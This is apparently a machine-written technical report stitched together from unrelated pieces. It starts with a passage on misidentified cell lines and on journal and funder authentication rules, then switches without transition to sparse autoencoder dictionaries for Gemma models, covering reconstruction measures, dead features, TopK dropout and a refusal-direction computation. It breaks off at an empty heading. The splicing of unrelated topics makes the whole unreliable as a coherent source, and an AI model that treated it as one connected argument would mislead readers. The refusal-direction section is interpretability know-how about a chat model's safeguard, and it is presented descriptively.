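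In random samples, 6.5% of the hits were wrong, and Horbach and Halffman put the maximum at 10%. Souren and colleagues point out that authors rarely name their cell lines in the title, abstract or keywords, so the search probably missed more papers than it wrongly included. The total may include papers whose conclusions still hold even though they used a false line.

Andrews and colleagues report that surveys testing the cells themselves have found 15–45% misidentified. Huang and colleagues found 46% among samples from 28 Chinese institutes, with 73% for lines established in China and 33% for the rest. These are percentages of the samples that reached a testing centre, where a popular false line can appear several times, so they don't show what share of all cell lines is false. In 2017, known false lines made up only 0.6% of the more than 80,000 cell lines on record, though most of the others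 are little used.

More recent figures from a British testing company, NorthGene, are lower. Ralston and Haskayne report on 1,328 established human lines that customers sent for authentication in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, 4.7% were misidentified and another 1.8% contained a second human line. In 2025 the figures were 2.4% and 1.6%. Customers who pay for testing may be more careful than most, or they may send cells they already suspect, so the bias could go either way. Most samples also came from western Europe. Looking up the names would not have caught these false or mixed lines, because none was on the public register. Their absence suggests that the mix-ups happened in the customers' own laboratories.

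### Why warnings were not enough

The register began as a published list in 2010. A volunteer group, the International Cell Line Authentication Committee, has maintained it since 2012, and by June 2021 it had 576 entries. Cellosaurus also displays a warning beside each line known to be false.

Publicizing a misidentified cell line has sometimes reduced its use, but more often researchers have kept using it. Fusenig and colleagues note that use of two lines, TSU-Pr1 and ECV-304, fell after researchers exposed them. The prostate cancer line ALVA-31 was found in 2001 to be another prostate line, PC-3. Horbach and Halffman found 22 later papers that referred to ALVA-31. Twenty had used it, and only two mentioned the mistake. One group repeated its ALVA-31 experiments in PC-3 to rule out an effect peculiar to one cell type, but the two lines were the same. *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines*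 reports that the number of publications using eight HeLa-contaminated lines also kept increasing after the contamination was announced.

A warning helps only those who look for it, and older papers still recommend the line under its wrong description. When the IJC began asking for proof of identity, some authors replied that the cells were a gift from another laboratory or had already appeared in several publications. People give much the same reasons for choosing an antibody. Grens reports in *Scientists Skip Cell Line Validation* that 52% of life scientists surveyed said they never validated their cell lines, citing cost, time and possible delays. Even a clear statement from the supplier may not be enough. Reputable suppliers of the WISH line say it derives from HeLa, but some researchers still use it to study the amnion, the membrane around a fetus.

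Harbut and colleagues contrast this with mycoplasma, first reported in cell cultures in 1956. Within a few years, the US Public Health Service required a test for cultures used to make viral vaccines, and contamination fell. Testing for misidentified lines was left to researchers, who would have to pay for the test and might lose months of work if it showed that a line was misidentified.

### What funders' and journals' rules achieved

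Funders and journals have since tried to make identity checks a condition of funding or publication. The US National Institutes of Health asks grant applicants to explain how they will authenticate key materials. No study here isolates the effect of that rule, but the general trend is discouraging. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* (Menke, Roelandse and colleagues, 2020) used software to examine the methods sections of about 1.6 million papers. Between 1997 and 2019, the share of cell lines that readers could uniquely identify barely changed, from 36.8% to 39.3%, while the share for antibodies rose from 11.6% to 43.3%.

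In 2019, 71% of *eLife* papers with cell lines mentioned authentication or a contamination check, compared with 52% in *Nature* and 34% in *Nature Communications*, even though the last two have the same publisher. These figures are rough, because the software that scanned the papers counted a mycoplasma test alone as sufficient and was relatively poor at detecting such statements. Menke and colleagues conclude that guidelines do little unless someone checks compliance.

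In 2007, the IJC's editors invited other leading journals to join it in requiring cell line authentication, but the few that replied said authors and reviewers were responsible for it. The IJC made authentication compulsory on its own in 2011. It returned about 13% of submissions that year for missing or invalid documents, and 17–18% in each of the next two years. The editors estimated that this added 240 hours of administrative work over the three years. Papers that came back with proper documents were slightly more likely to be accepted than submissions in general, so the journal didn't seem to lose good papers because of the rule.

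It also kept false lines out. Use of one false line, HBL-100, fell to zero in the IJC while rising in other journals, though this comes from a search of titles and abstracts only. Between July 2018 and June 2021, the editors examined 747 manuscripts with 4,138 human cell lines and found that 216 of the lines (5.2%) were false. About 40% of those were not listed as false in Cellosaurus, so only a test could have revealed them. Six manuscripts came with clearly falsified documents.

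The rule did much less for the literature as a whole. By March 2023 the journal had followed up 106 manuscripts it had rejected or returned because of cell line problems. Other journals had published 78 of them, 72 with the false data still included. In an earlier follow-up of 63 manuscripts, five had been published with the false line under a new name, although the editors had told all the authors what was wrong.

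A check at submission also comes after the experiments, when authors have the most to lose from a bad result. Suppliers test lines earlier, and some evidence suggests that this helps. Souren and colleagues cite the German cell bank DSMZ's records on 848 leukaemia and lymphoma lines received between 1990 and 2014. Contamination fell from 15% to 6% among lines that came from their originators or from certified banks, but stayed at 14–18% among lines that laboratories had passed to one another.

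## Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2: what reconstruction figures show

Google DeepMind has released two large suites of sparse dictionaries for its open Gemma models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, which covers Gemma 2. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, which covers Gemma 3 and came out in December 2025. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation now presents the new suite first and keeps the old one for people who still work with Gemma 2.

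### What the suites contain

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: every layer of 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | Gemma 3: every layer of 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Chat versions | Three layers of 9B | All five sizes |
| Dictionary types | SAEs, plus transcoders for 2B | SAEs, transcoders and multi-layer dictionaries |
| Features per dictionary | 16,000 to 1 million | 16,000 to 1 million |
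| Training text | Like Gemma 1's pretraining text | Like Gemma 3's pretraining text, then chats for the chat versions |

Both suites use JumpReLU and have SAEs at three points in a layer: the output of the attention heads, which move information between tokens; the output of the MLP; and the residual stream, the running total to which every attention block and MLP adds its result.

Gemma Scope 2 includes every transcoder with and without a "skip connection", an extra matrix that maps the MLP's input directly to the predicted output. The matrix represents the MLP's linear part, so the features only have to represent the rest. The multi-layer dictionaries are for tracing features that span several layers.

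For every layer, McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries with a target L0 of 10 or 100. At four layers in each model, they offer more widths, targets of 10, 50 and 150, and extra random seeds for one setting. A dictionary with a higher L0 reconstructs better because it uses more features for each input, and at the same L0 a wider dictionary usually reconstructs better than a narrower one. A reconstruction figure is therefore hard to interpret without the L0 and width.

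Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card for the 4B chat model sorts the dictionaries by L0 into "small" (10–20), "medium" (30–60) and "large" (60–150). For most tasks, it recommends a medium L0 and 64,000 or 256,000 features. Each dictionary's configuration file gives its exact L0.

The card has no reconstruction figures, and the Gemma Scope 2 technical paper has few. For SAEs, McDougall and colleagues plot reconstruction only for the residual stream of the 1B model. Unless they note otherwise, they measured it on pretraining text, although half the suite is for chat models. They also put "a select few" dictionaries through an extra training step that reduces the loss increase, but don't say which. For the original Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues gave the amount of training text for each width, from 4 billion tokens for the narrowest SAEs to 16 billion for the widest. The Gemma Scope 2 paper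 doesn't list these amounts.

The 4B card also contains mistakes. It gives the source of the SAEs as gemma-v3-270m-pt, the pretrained version of a much smaller model. Its sample code loads layer 12 from a folder that, according to McDougall and colleagues, should hold only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. It also describes a folder of cross-layer transcoders, which Google trained only for the 270M and 1B models. Google probably reused one text for many cards. The files may be fine, but someone who copied the card into a methods section would name the wrong model.

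### Checking that the dictionary and the model belong together

No single test identifies a dictionary the way STR profiling identifies a cell line, so the user has to compare the details one by one. A pretrained model and its chat version produce activations of the same size, as do different layers of one model, so a dictionary used with the wrong model or layer often runs without an error message.

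- Model and variant: the size, the generation, and whether it is the pretrained or the chat version. Dictionaries often carry over fairly well from one version to the other, which makes a mix-up harder to notice.
- Layer: both suites count from zero, so layer 12 is the thirteenth.
- Point of attachment: the MLP output and the residual stream also have the same number of entries. The MLP SAEs expect the output after the normalisation step that follows the MLP.
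- Input scaling: whether the dictionary expects raw activations or rescaled ones.
- Special tokens: which markers, such as the one at the start of every text, the supplier left out of training.
- File version: the full file name, with width and L0, and the repository's revision code, since a supplier can replace a file without renaming it.

Users can easily scale activations incorrectly when they reuse these SAEs. During training, Lieberum and colleagues divided every activation by a constant, C, chosen so that the average squared length was one. Before release, they built C into the thresholds and biases so that the SAEs accept raw activations. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, activations have an average length of 149, according to Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page. Dividing by C again would shrink the encoder's dot products about 150-fold while the thresholds stayed the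 same, so few features would be likely to fire. Anyone who wants to train the SAEs further has to undo the rescaling. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, did not know C, so they estimated it from their own text.

The Gemma 2 transcoders also need their input in a particular form. Before each MLP, the model divides the activation by its typical size and then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. Lieberum and colleagues moved the gains into the MLP's weights before training the transcoders, so the correct input is the vector without the gains. They supply code that loads the model in this form. A user who loads the standard model and attaches a transcoder at the MLP's input gives it the wrong vector. McDougall and colleagues describe the same attachment point for the new transcoders but don't mention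 the gains, so a user may need to try the input with and without them.

Special tokens can by themselves distort a measurement. In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, ShayanShamsi applied an SAE for the pretrained 9B model to the chat version. The file name gave an L0 of 68. On the first token, 5,245 features fired, about a third of the dictionary. The average on the other 82 tokens was 105. Including the first token raises the average to 167, so that token accounts for more of the discrepancy than all the others combined. Google replied that chat models have larger activations, which makes more features fire. That would explain the average of 105 on the other tokens. The first token was presumably the start marker, which Lieberum and colleagues excluded from both training and evaluation, so the SAE had never learned to handle it.

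Neuronpedia's page for the layer 12 SAE lists the architecture as JumpReLU but the activation function as ReLU. It lists the Pile under "Dataset", but Lieberum and colleagues trained on text like Gemma 1's pretraining data, so for this SAE, at least, the dataset listed there isn't the one used for training.

### Three measures of reconstruction

Written out, the fraction of variance unexplained is:

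FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Both sums run over all the tokens in the test, and x̄ is the average activation. For a transcoder, the MLP's output y replaces x. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and a score above 1 means the dictionary does worse than always predicting the average.

The other two measures depend on what the model does with the reconstruction. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. Let L be the model's normal loss, L̂ the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L₀ the loss when zeros replace it. Then:

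loss increase = L̂ − L

loss recovered = (L₀ − L̂) ÷ (L₀ − L)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.40 nats, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.55, and the loss with the layer zeroed is 12.40. The reconstruction raises the loss by 0.15 nats, which means that the model gives the correct next token about 14% less probability (as a geometric average). The loss recovered for the same dictionary is (12.40 − 2.55) ÷ (12.40 − 2.40), or 98.5%, which sounds nearly perfect.

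The layer 12 SAE on Neuronpedia has almost the same figures. The loss is 2.94 normally, 3.05 with the SAE and 12.44 with the layer zeroed, which gives a loss increase of 0.11 nats and a score of 0.99. The same page reports an explained variance of only 0.75, so a quarter of the variance is missing (an FVU of 0.25), which a reader couldn't tell from the 0.99 score alone.

Loss recovered looks high because it is measured against a weak baseline. Gemma 2 chooses among about 256,000 tokens, and guessing evenly among them would give a loss of ln 256,000, or 12.45. Zeroing the residual stream therefore reduces the model to guessing evenly, and almost any dictionary does much better than that. In the example above, a dictionary that raised the loss by one nat would still score 90%, although the model would typically give the correct token only 37% of its former probability.

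The "loss recovered" score also depends on where the dictionary attaches. Zeroing a single MLP's output does much less damage than zeroing the residual stream, because the other components' outputs remain in the stream. If zeroing one MLP raised the loss from 2.40 to 2.70, a dictionary with the same loss increase of 0.15 would score 50%. Lieberum and colleagues avoid this problem by using the loss increase as their main measure. A user who has only a "loss recovered" score should look for the three losses used to calculate it.

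### Recognising a loading mistake

A user can check the setup by comparing these measures with the supplier's. Before inserting the dictionary, it helps to confirm that the unmodified model has about the published loss and that putting its own activations back in place leaves that loss unchanged. If the loss changes, the replacement code is at fault. Once both tests pass, the user can insert the dictionary and measure L0, FVU and the loss increase on text similar to the supplier's.

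Small differences in reconstruction figures are normal. Lieberum and colleagues found that running everything at lower numerical precision had a negligible effect. The kind of text matters more. On subsets of the Pile, the loss increase was smallest for formulaic mathematics problems. It was largest for Europarl, a multilingual collection, probably because the training text was mostly English.

A loading mistake usually causes a much bigger gap. If the supplier of the Llama transcoder had published its FVU of 0.15, a user who chose the wrong activation function and measured 0.99 would know to recheck the list of details. Without a published figure, the user might conclude that the transcoder itself was bad.

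A large gap can also occur when the test passages are longer than those used in training. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports an explained variance of 98.37% for the layer 1 SAE. When another researcher tested that SAE on longer passages, the explained variance was still 95%, but the loss had risen from about 3.3 to 6.45. Cutting the passages to 128 tokens, the length used in training, reproduced the published results. The SAE had been loaded correctly but failed on longer text, and explained variance alone would hardly have revealed this.

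Most Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have no published reconstruction figure to compare with. Users can check a dictionary's L0 against the configuration file, and compare its reconstruction with that of dictionaries of the same width and L0 at neighbouring layers. A dictionary that reconstructs far worse than its neighbours is worth investigating.

### Why error and loss can disagree

FVU weights errors in all directions equally, but later layers don't use all directions equally. In an extreme case, 90% of the variance could lie in directions that no later layer uses. A dictionary that reconstructed only those directions would have a low FVU of 0.10 but lose all the information that later layers use, while one that reconstructed only the remaining 10% would have an FVU of 0.90 without increasing the model's loss.

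Real dictionaries show milder versions of this. In both suites, FVU is about the same at the three attachment points, but the loss increase is consistently higher for the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because everything later in the model depends on the residual stream, whereas one MLP contributes only a small part of it, so even a large error in an MLP's output is a small error in the residual stream.

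Gemma Scope reports another mismatch between loss and FVU, for SAEs trained on the pretrained 9B model and run on the chat model's own replies. The loss increase was almost as small as for SAEs trained on the chat model, but the gap in FVU was wider. The paper suggests that chat training adds some features that the SAEs miss, which worsens FVU but barely affects the loss because those features matter little for predicting the next token. That could be acceptable for studying ordinary next-token prediction, but the missing features may be the ones that matter to a user studying how chat training changed the model, so FVU is the better warning in that case.

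A lower loss can also be misleading. Inserting the pretrained model's SAE into the chat model sometimes lowered the chat model's loss on users' tokens. Lieberum and colleagues point out that chat training doesn't reward a model for predicting what users write, so the chat model's loss without the SAE isn't a meaningful target on those tokens.

### What a short fine-tune changes

A supplier can reduce the loss increase cheaply without starting again. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs in the usual way on squared error and then changed the objective for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical run:

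fine-tuning loss = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

KL measures how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The weight α is reset for every batch so that both terms count equally. On Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M, this step cut the loss increase by 20–50%. In the worked example, the loss increase would fall from 0.15 nats to between 0.12 and 0.075. Loss recovered would rise only from 98.5% to between 98.8% and 99.25%, so a large relative improvement would barely change that score.

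Several other adjustments gave similar gains, but combining them added little. Even a very restricted change to the SAE's weights gave more than half of the benefit. Karvonen concludes that ordinary training leaves one common error that is easy to correct. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* similarly reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts a large part of an SAE's error, so the error isn't just noise.

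Better predictions did not reliably mean more useful features. On SAEBench, a set of tests that includes classifying text with a few features, fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved on some tests and got worse on others. TopK SAEs changed less, and not consistently. SAEs that Karvonen trained on the combined objective from start to finish reached a similar loss but did notably worse on several tests. Training on KL alone gave virtually the same loss as the combined objective but a much larger squared error. These comparisons hold the model fixed, so they are good evidence that the loss increase doesn't determine the squared error or the usefulness of the features.

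McDougall and colleagues applied a version of this brief final training stage to a "select few" Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, which they don't name. If one dictionary has half the loss increase of another, this extra training may be the reason.

### Lower error and a worse text detector

Dugan and colleagues used SAEs to detect AI-written text. They chose Gemma Scope because it was by far the most popular set, and built classifiers from the features at four layers of Gemma 2 2B. For one classifier, they trained the SAEs further on the base model's activations for the detection text. For another, they fine-tuned the model as a detector and then trained the SAEs on that detector's activations.

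The SAEs for the detector had far lower error. The table gives their FVU and F1 scores on COLING, a collection with text from 41 language models. F1 combines the share of AI texts that a classifier catches with the share of its flagged texts that are AI-written. The development set resembles the training text, and the other three sets test generalisation.

| Classifier | FVU | COLING development | COLING devtest | COLING test | RAID |
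|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs on the base model | 11–15% | 92.6 | 93.5 | 92.2 | 91.8 |
| SAEs on the detector | 3–5% | 97.5 | 86.6 | 76.1 | 92.5 |
| Detector without SAEs | – | 98.0 | 86.8 | 75.2 | 89.3 |

The lower-error SAEs did better on familiar text but much worse on the COLING test set. On RAID, the F1 scores were close, but with false alarms held to 5%, the lower-error SAEs detected 61.5% of AI texts, compared with 85.5% for the others.

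Dugan and colleagues see this as another sign that SAEs with better reconstruction are not always more useful. The last row of the table suggests a narrower reading. The fine-tuned detector generalises badly even without SAEs, so SAEs that reproduce it accurately also generalise badly. Its activations are probably also easier to reconstruct. At layer 22, the SAEs needed an average of 7 active features for the detector and 74 for the base model, perhaps because a model trained on one yes-or-no question has less to represent. The result is a strong reason not to compare FVU between models, but only weak evidence that lower error makes a dictionary worse on the same model. Karvonen's comparisons are better evidence on whether it does.

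### Reconstruction as a first check

Reconstruction is worth measuring early mainly because it takes little data and effort. Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, which is roughly 0.05% of the text they used to train their smallest SAEs. Neuronpedia used 409,600 tokens. The user doesn't need labelled examples or a judgement about what any feature means. They can compare the result with a published figure, if there is one. If the FVU is near 1, further work should wait until someone has found the cause.

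A difference in reconstruction figures doesn't always have a clear cause. Lieberum and colleagues found that their transcoders raised the loss more than MLP-output SAEs did at the same L0, the reverse of what Dunefsky and colleagues had found in GPT-2 Small. The possible explanations Lieberum and colleagues gave included a real difference between the models, different training methods, and a coding error by either team.

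A good reconstruction score is harder to interpret than a bad one. Lieberum and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality. Neither suite comes with a minimum acceptable score. On synthetic data, where researchers know the true features, an SAE can reconstruct well and still fail to recover most of those features.

Averages also hide rare failures. Suppose a concept matters on one token in 10,000 and the dictionary misses it completely, which raises the loss on that token by 2 nats. The average loss rises by 0.0002 nats, too little to notice. A user who wants to study that concept can collect passages that contain it and measure the loss increase on the relevant tokens alone.

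## Dead features: how the count depends on the test

A dictionary's stated width includes dead features, which never fire. They take up memory but contribute nothing to reconstruction, so a dictionary can have good reconstruction figures and still have far fewer working features than its stated width. The measured share of dead features depends on how much text the supplier tested, what kind of text it was, and how rarely a feature must fire to count as dead.

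### Why features die

Training adjusts a feature only through the tokens on which it fires. On every other token its value is zero, and a slight change to its encoder row does not affect the reconstruction. If a feature stops firing altogether, training no longer adjusts it, and it often stays dead.

Some features are dead before training starts. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with identical settings on two models. Almost no features died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The paper traces such deaths to activations whose average lies far from zero. A feature's dot product with an activation has a constant part, from the average, and a part that varies with the input. If the varying part runs from −3 to 3, a feature with a constant part of −10 never fires because the total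 is always negative, while one with a constant part of +10 fires on every input. Only features roughly at right angles to the average respond to differences between inputs. Subtracting the average from the activations first removes the constant part.

Suppliers have several ways to keep features alive. Resampling gives dead features new weights at set points during training. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, relied mainly on two other methods. They started each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction, and they added an auxiliary loss that trains dead features on whatever the live ones missed:

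e = x − x̂

auxiliary loss = ‖e − ê‖²

Here ê is a reconstruction of the error e from dead features only, typically the 512 with the highest scores. The auxiliary loss has a weight of about 1/32 and adds roughly 10% to the compute required. Without either method, up to 90% of features died in a two-million-feature SAE for GPT-2 Small.

Sparser dictionaries tend to have more dead features. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports on SAEs with 9,216 features, trained on vectors that a Gemini model produces for medical search. With 256 active features per vector, 4% of the dictionary was dead. With 64, the figure was 29%, and the auxiliary loss cut it to 0.4%. A similar loss worked less well in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), where some of the sparser SAEs still had dead features at the end of training.

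### Dead shares from 2024 to 2026

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a feature as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues used the same limit for their SAE on GPT-4.

| Model | Features | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
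| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The largest Claude dictionary was eight times as wide as the middle one but had only about four times as many live features. The GPT-4 dictionary was half as wide as the largest Claude one but had more live features. The auxiliary loss may explain much of that difference, although the models, activation functions and sparsity also differed. The GPT-2 experiment is better evidence that the auxiliary loss and matched starting weights keep features alive, because it compared SAEs on the same model.

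More recent results still range from almost none to about half. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports at most three dead features out of 16,384 in any of its eight training runs. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 3% of features dead in a GPT-2 dictionary. For Gemma 2 9B, it reports 24% dead with 16,384 features and 49% with 65,536. These dictionaries were trained on only 10 million tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for Gemma Scope, and longer training might have revived some of the dead features.

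The big public suites are less informative. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) released SAEs for seven Qwen models and describes the number of dead features in almost all of them as "negligible", but gives no figure or definition. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues plot how often features fire over 51 million tokens but don't state a dead share. The same gap appears in work on private models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a GPT-4o dictionary with 2.1 million features. Their table of training settings includes the 10-million-token limit but not the number of features that counted as dead under it.

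### How much text it takes to see a rare feature

Other researchers use different limits. In the weather-model paper, a feature is dead if it hasn't fired after 5 million inputs. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a window of 10 to 50 million tokens, and warns that counting over a single batch often misclassifies rarely firing features as dead. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a dead feature is one that never fires on the evaluation set, whatever the size of the set. Neuronpedia's page for a Gemma Scope SAE lists a "Dead Latent Threshold" of 15, presumably meaning that the test skips features that fire fewer than 15 times. A supplier could also set a minimum rate, such as one firing per million tokens.

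These rules can disagree about the same feature. If a feature fires on a random token with probability p, the chance that it never fires in N tokens is:

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

A feature that fires on average once per million tokens has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of being missed by a one-million-token test. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the tester needs about three million tokens, enough for the expected number of firings to reach ln 20, or about 3.

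| Tokens tested | Missed, if it fires once per million | Missed, if it fires once per 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 90% |
| 3 million | 5% | 74% |
| 10 million | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 51 million | practically never | 0.6% |

A feature that fires on average once per two million tokens is dead under a minimum rate of one per million. Under the 10-million-token rule, it has only a 0.7% chance of being counted as dead. On an evaluation set of one million tokens, that chance is 61%. A supplier could therefore lower the share of features it reports as dead just by testing on more text.

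The formula assumes that firings are scattered at random, but a feature for a rare topic may fire many times in one document and not at all in most others. If it fires ten times in each relevant document, an average of one firing per million tokens means one relevant document per ten million tokens. A one-million-token test then misses the feature about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it fire requires roughly 30 million tokens. For the same number of tokens, testing many short documents is better than testing a few long ones.

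A feature that rarely fires can also have one of the most accurate descriptions in its dictionary. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for a raised half of the diaphragm that fired on 159 of 500,000 data points. In a test on 1,000 points, it would have a 73% chance of never firing. Predictions of when it fired, based on its written description, had an F1 score of 0.97, among the highest in that dictionary.

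One activation is not enough to label a feature. *TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) built a catalogue of features from a model of health records. Its check of which features came back after retraining counted only those with at least 100 activations. A feature that fires once per million tokens would need about 100 million tokens to reach that threshold.

### Dead everywhere or silent on the user's text

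When users run a dictionary on their own text, most features will never fire, and this is usually normal. A TopK dictionary with k = 64 can activate at most 64,000 different features on 1,000 tokens. If it has 2.1 million features, like the GPT-4o dictionary, at least about 97% of them cannot fire on that text. The actual share will be higher because many features fire on more than one token.

To tell whether a feature is dead or just inactive on the user's text, the user has to run the dictionary on a large sample similar to the supplier's training text. If the feature fires on that sample, it works, and its inactivity on the user's text may be evidence that its concept is absent there. But the feature can still miss the concept when it is present, if the two kinds of text differ enough. If the feature fires on neither, the user should treat it as dead and draw no conclusion from its inactivity.

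### What the dead share says about a dictionary

The dead share is a good measure of wasted capacity. Anyone comparing dictionaries of different widths should use the number of live features in each, counted on the same text. A dead share far above that of similar dictionaries from the same supplier also suggests a training fault, though it doesn't identify the cause. The dictionary may be too wide for its layer, but it may also be too narrow, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers as a hypothesis for the transcoders in the lower layers of Gemma 3 4B.

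The number of dead features is a poor guide to whether the live ones have a clear meaning. Templeton and colleagues' best-known feature, whose strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, came from the dictionary in which 65% of features were dead. Gao and colleagues had only 7% dead features in their GPT-4 dictionary, but a large fraction of the activations they sampled at random did not fit a single clear meaning. The auxiliary loss may make the count a worse guide, since it trains revived features to reduce error whether or not they match a concept.

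### Features that fire almost always

Some features have the opposite problem and fire on a large share of tokens. They are likely to appear in any list of the features active on a passage, so a user learns little about the passage from seeing them there. A user can recognise them by measuring how often they fire on ordinary text.

Gao and colleagues examined the most active features in a range of SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small. The same two features always ranked highest. One fired on about 40% of tokens, more often late in a passage, and the other on about 35%, more often early. Others responded to the first token or to repetitive text. Several were paired with a feature pointing in nearly the opposite direction, and the less active feature in each pair seemed to have no meaning. Gao and colleagues guessed that these pairs were a failure of training.

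Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training causes these frequent features. They removed the directions the features span from the model's activations, then trained new SAEs on what was left. Few new frequent features appeared, which suggests that frequent features come from the activations and not from accidents of training. Sun and colleagues also linked many of them to functions such as tracking position or marking parts of speech. This is stronger evidence than the guess about failed training, but it doesn't show that every frequent feature is meaningful, because an off-centre average, as in the AlphaFold3 case, can also make a feature fire on everything.

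Suppliers can suppress frequent features during training. McDougall and colleagues penalized them and found that a strong penalty removed every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens. If Gemma 3 tracks position much as GPT-2 does, an SAE trained this way has to spread positional information over several rarer features or leave it in the reconstruction error. A user studying position might then find no single feature for it, even though the model represents it.

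### Features that TopK leaves out

A live feature can also fail to fire when its concept is present. With TopK, a feature fires only if its score is among the k highest on that input, so it can drop out when other features' scores rise, even if its own score hardly changes. In one example from Huang, Jiang and colleagues, a GPT-2 dictionary kept the top 128 features and the feature of interest ranked 128th. Rewording the sentence without changing its content moved the feature to 155th, so its value became zero.

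Huang, Jiang and colleagues measured how often this happens by calculating the probability that each feature active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For GPT-2, they trained dictionaries with three widths and three values of k, using three random seeds for each combination. The table averages over the widths and covers "rare" features, meaning those active on 0.5–5% of vectors from texts not used in the paraphrase test.

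| k | Rare features still active after paraphrase | Inputs with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Width made little difference. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so a user who chose a dictionary by its reconstruction error would have picked one with less dependable rare features. Those features were probably less dependable because scores lie closer together further down the ranking, so at k = 128 a small change in wording can reorder many features. After paraphrasing, 94% of the active features closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

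Part of the decline may come from which activations the test counts. A larger k admits weaker activations, which are easier to lose and which a smaller k would have excluded. The lower percentage therefore doesn't prove that a given feature detects its concept less often at k = 128. Some features may also track wording that the paraphrase changed. The test used one averaged vector for each short text, but the SAEs were trained on single tokens, so the percentages may not apply to token-by-token use. The percentages also vary between models. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, over 90% of rare features stayed active even at k = 128.

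Huang, Jiang and colleagues then trained dictionaries to keep active features above the cutoff when the text was paraphrased. On new GPT-2 texts, the share of rare features that stayed active rose from 47% to 56%. Reconstruction hardly changed, and neither did the number of live features, so counting dead features would not have distinguished the two versions. The same training gave no improvement on Gemma 2 9B.

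If a TopK dictionary gives a feature a value of zero, the user can check the feature's score before the cutoff. If that score is positive and just misses the top k, the zero is weak evidence that the concept is absent. Raising k after training is risky, because Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction improved slightly just above the trained value and then became substantially worse. JumpReLU dictionaries such as Gemma Scope compare each feature's score with its own threshold, so a rise in other features' scores can't set it to zero, but a small fall in its own score can.

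## The refusal direction: a dictionary trained on the wrong text

A dictionary can have good reconstruction figures and few dead features but still lack a usable feature for the concept a user wants to study, because that concept was rare in its training text. The clearest example is refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Suppliers mostly train dictionaries on web pages and similar documents, which contain few requests to a chatbot and few refusals.

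Users may apply a dictionary to different text from the text it was trained on. They may also apply it to a chat model when it was trained on the base model (the version before chat training), or to a compressed copy of the model that needs less memory. Many users have two of these three mismatches at once, so it helps to know how much harm each does.

### What the refusal direction is

To find a refusal direction, researchers run a chat model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They record the activation at the last token before the model's reply, average it over each set, and subtract:

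r = x̄(harmful) − x̄(harmless)

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work which found that a single direction captures refusal. This makes refusal a good test for a dictionary, because researchers know what the dictionary should find, which they don't for most concepts.

A dictionary's version of the direction comes from replacing each activation with its reconstruction, x̂ = Dz + c. The constant c is the same in both averages, so it cancels:

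r̂ = D(z̄(harmful) − z̄(harmless))

The rebuilt direction r̂ is therefore a sum of decoder directions, each weighted by how much more strongly its feature fires on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The cosine similarity between r and r̂ measures how well the whole dictionary reconstructs r (1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular). To test whether a few features are enough, researchers keep the k features with the largest weights, refit those weights to match r as closely as possible, and measure the remaining error.

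### Web text against chat text

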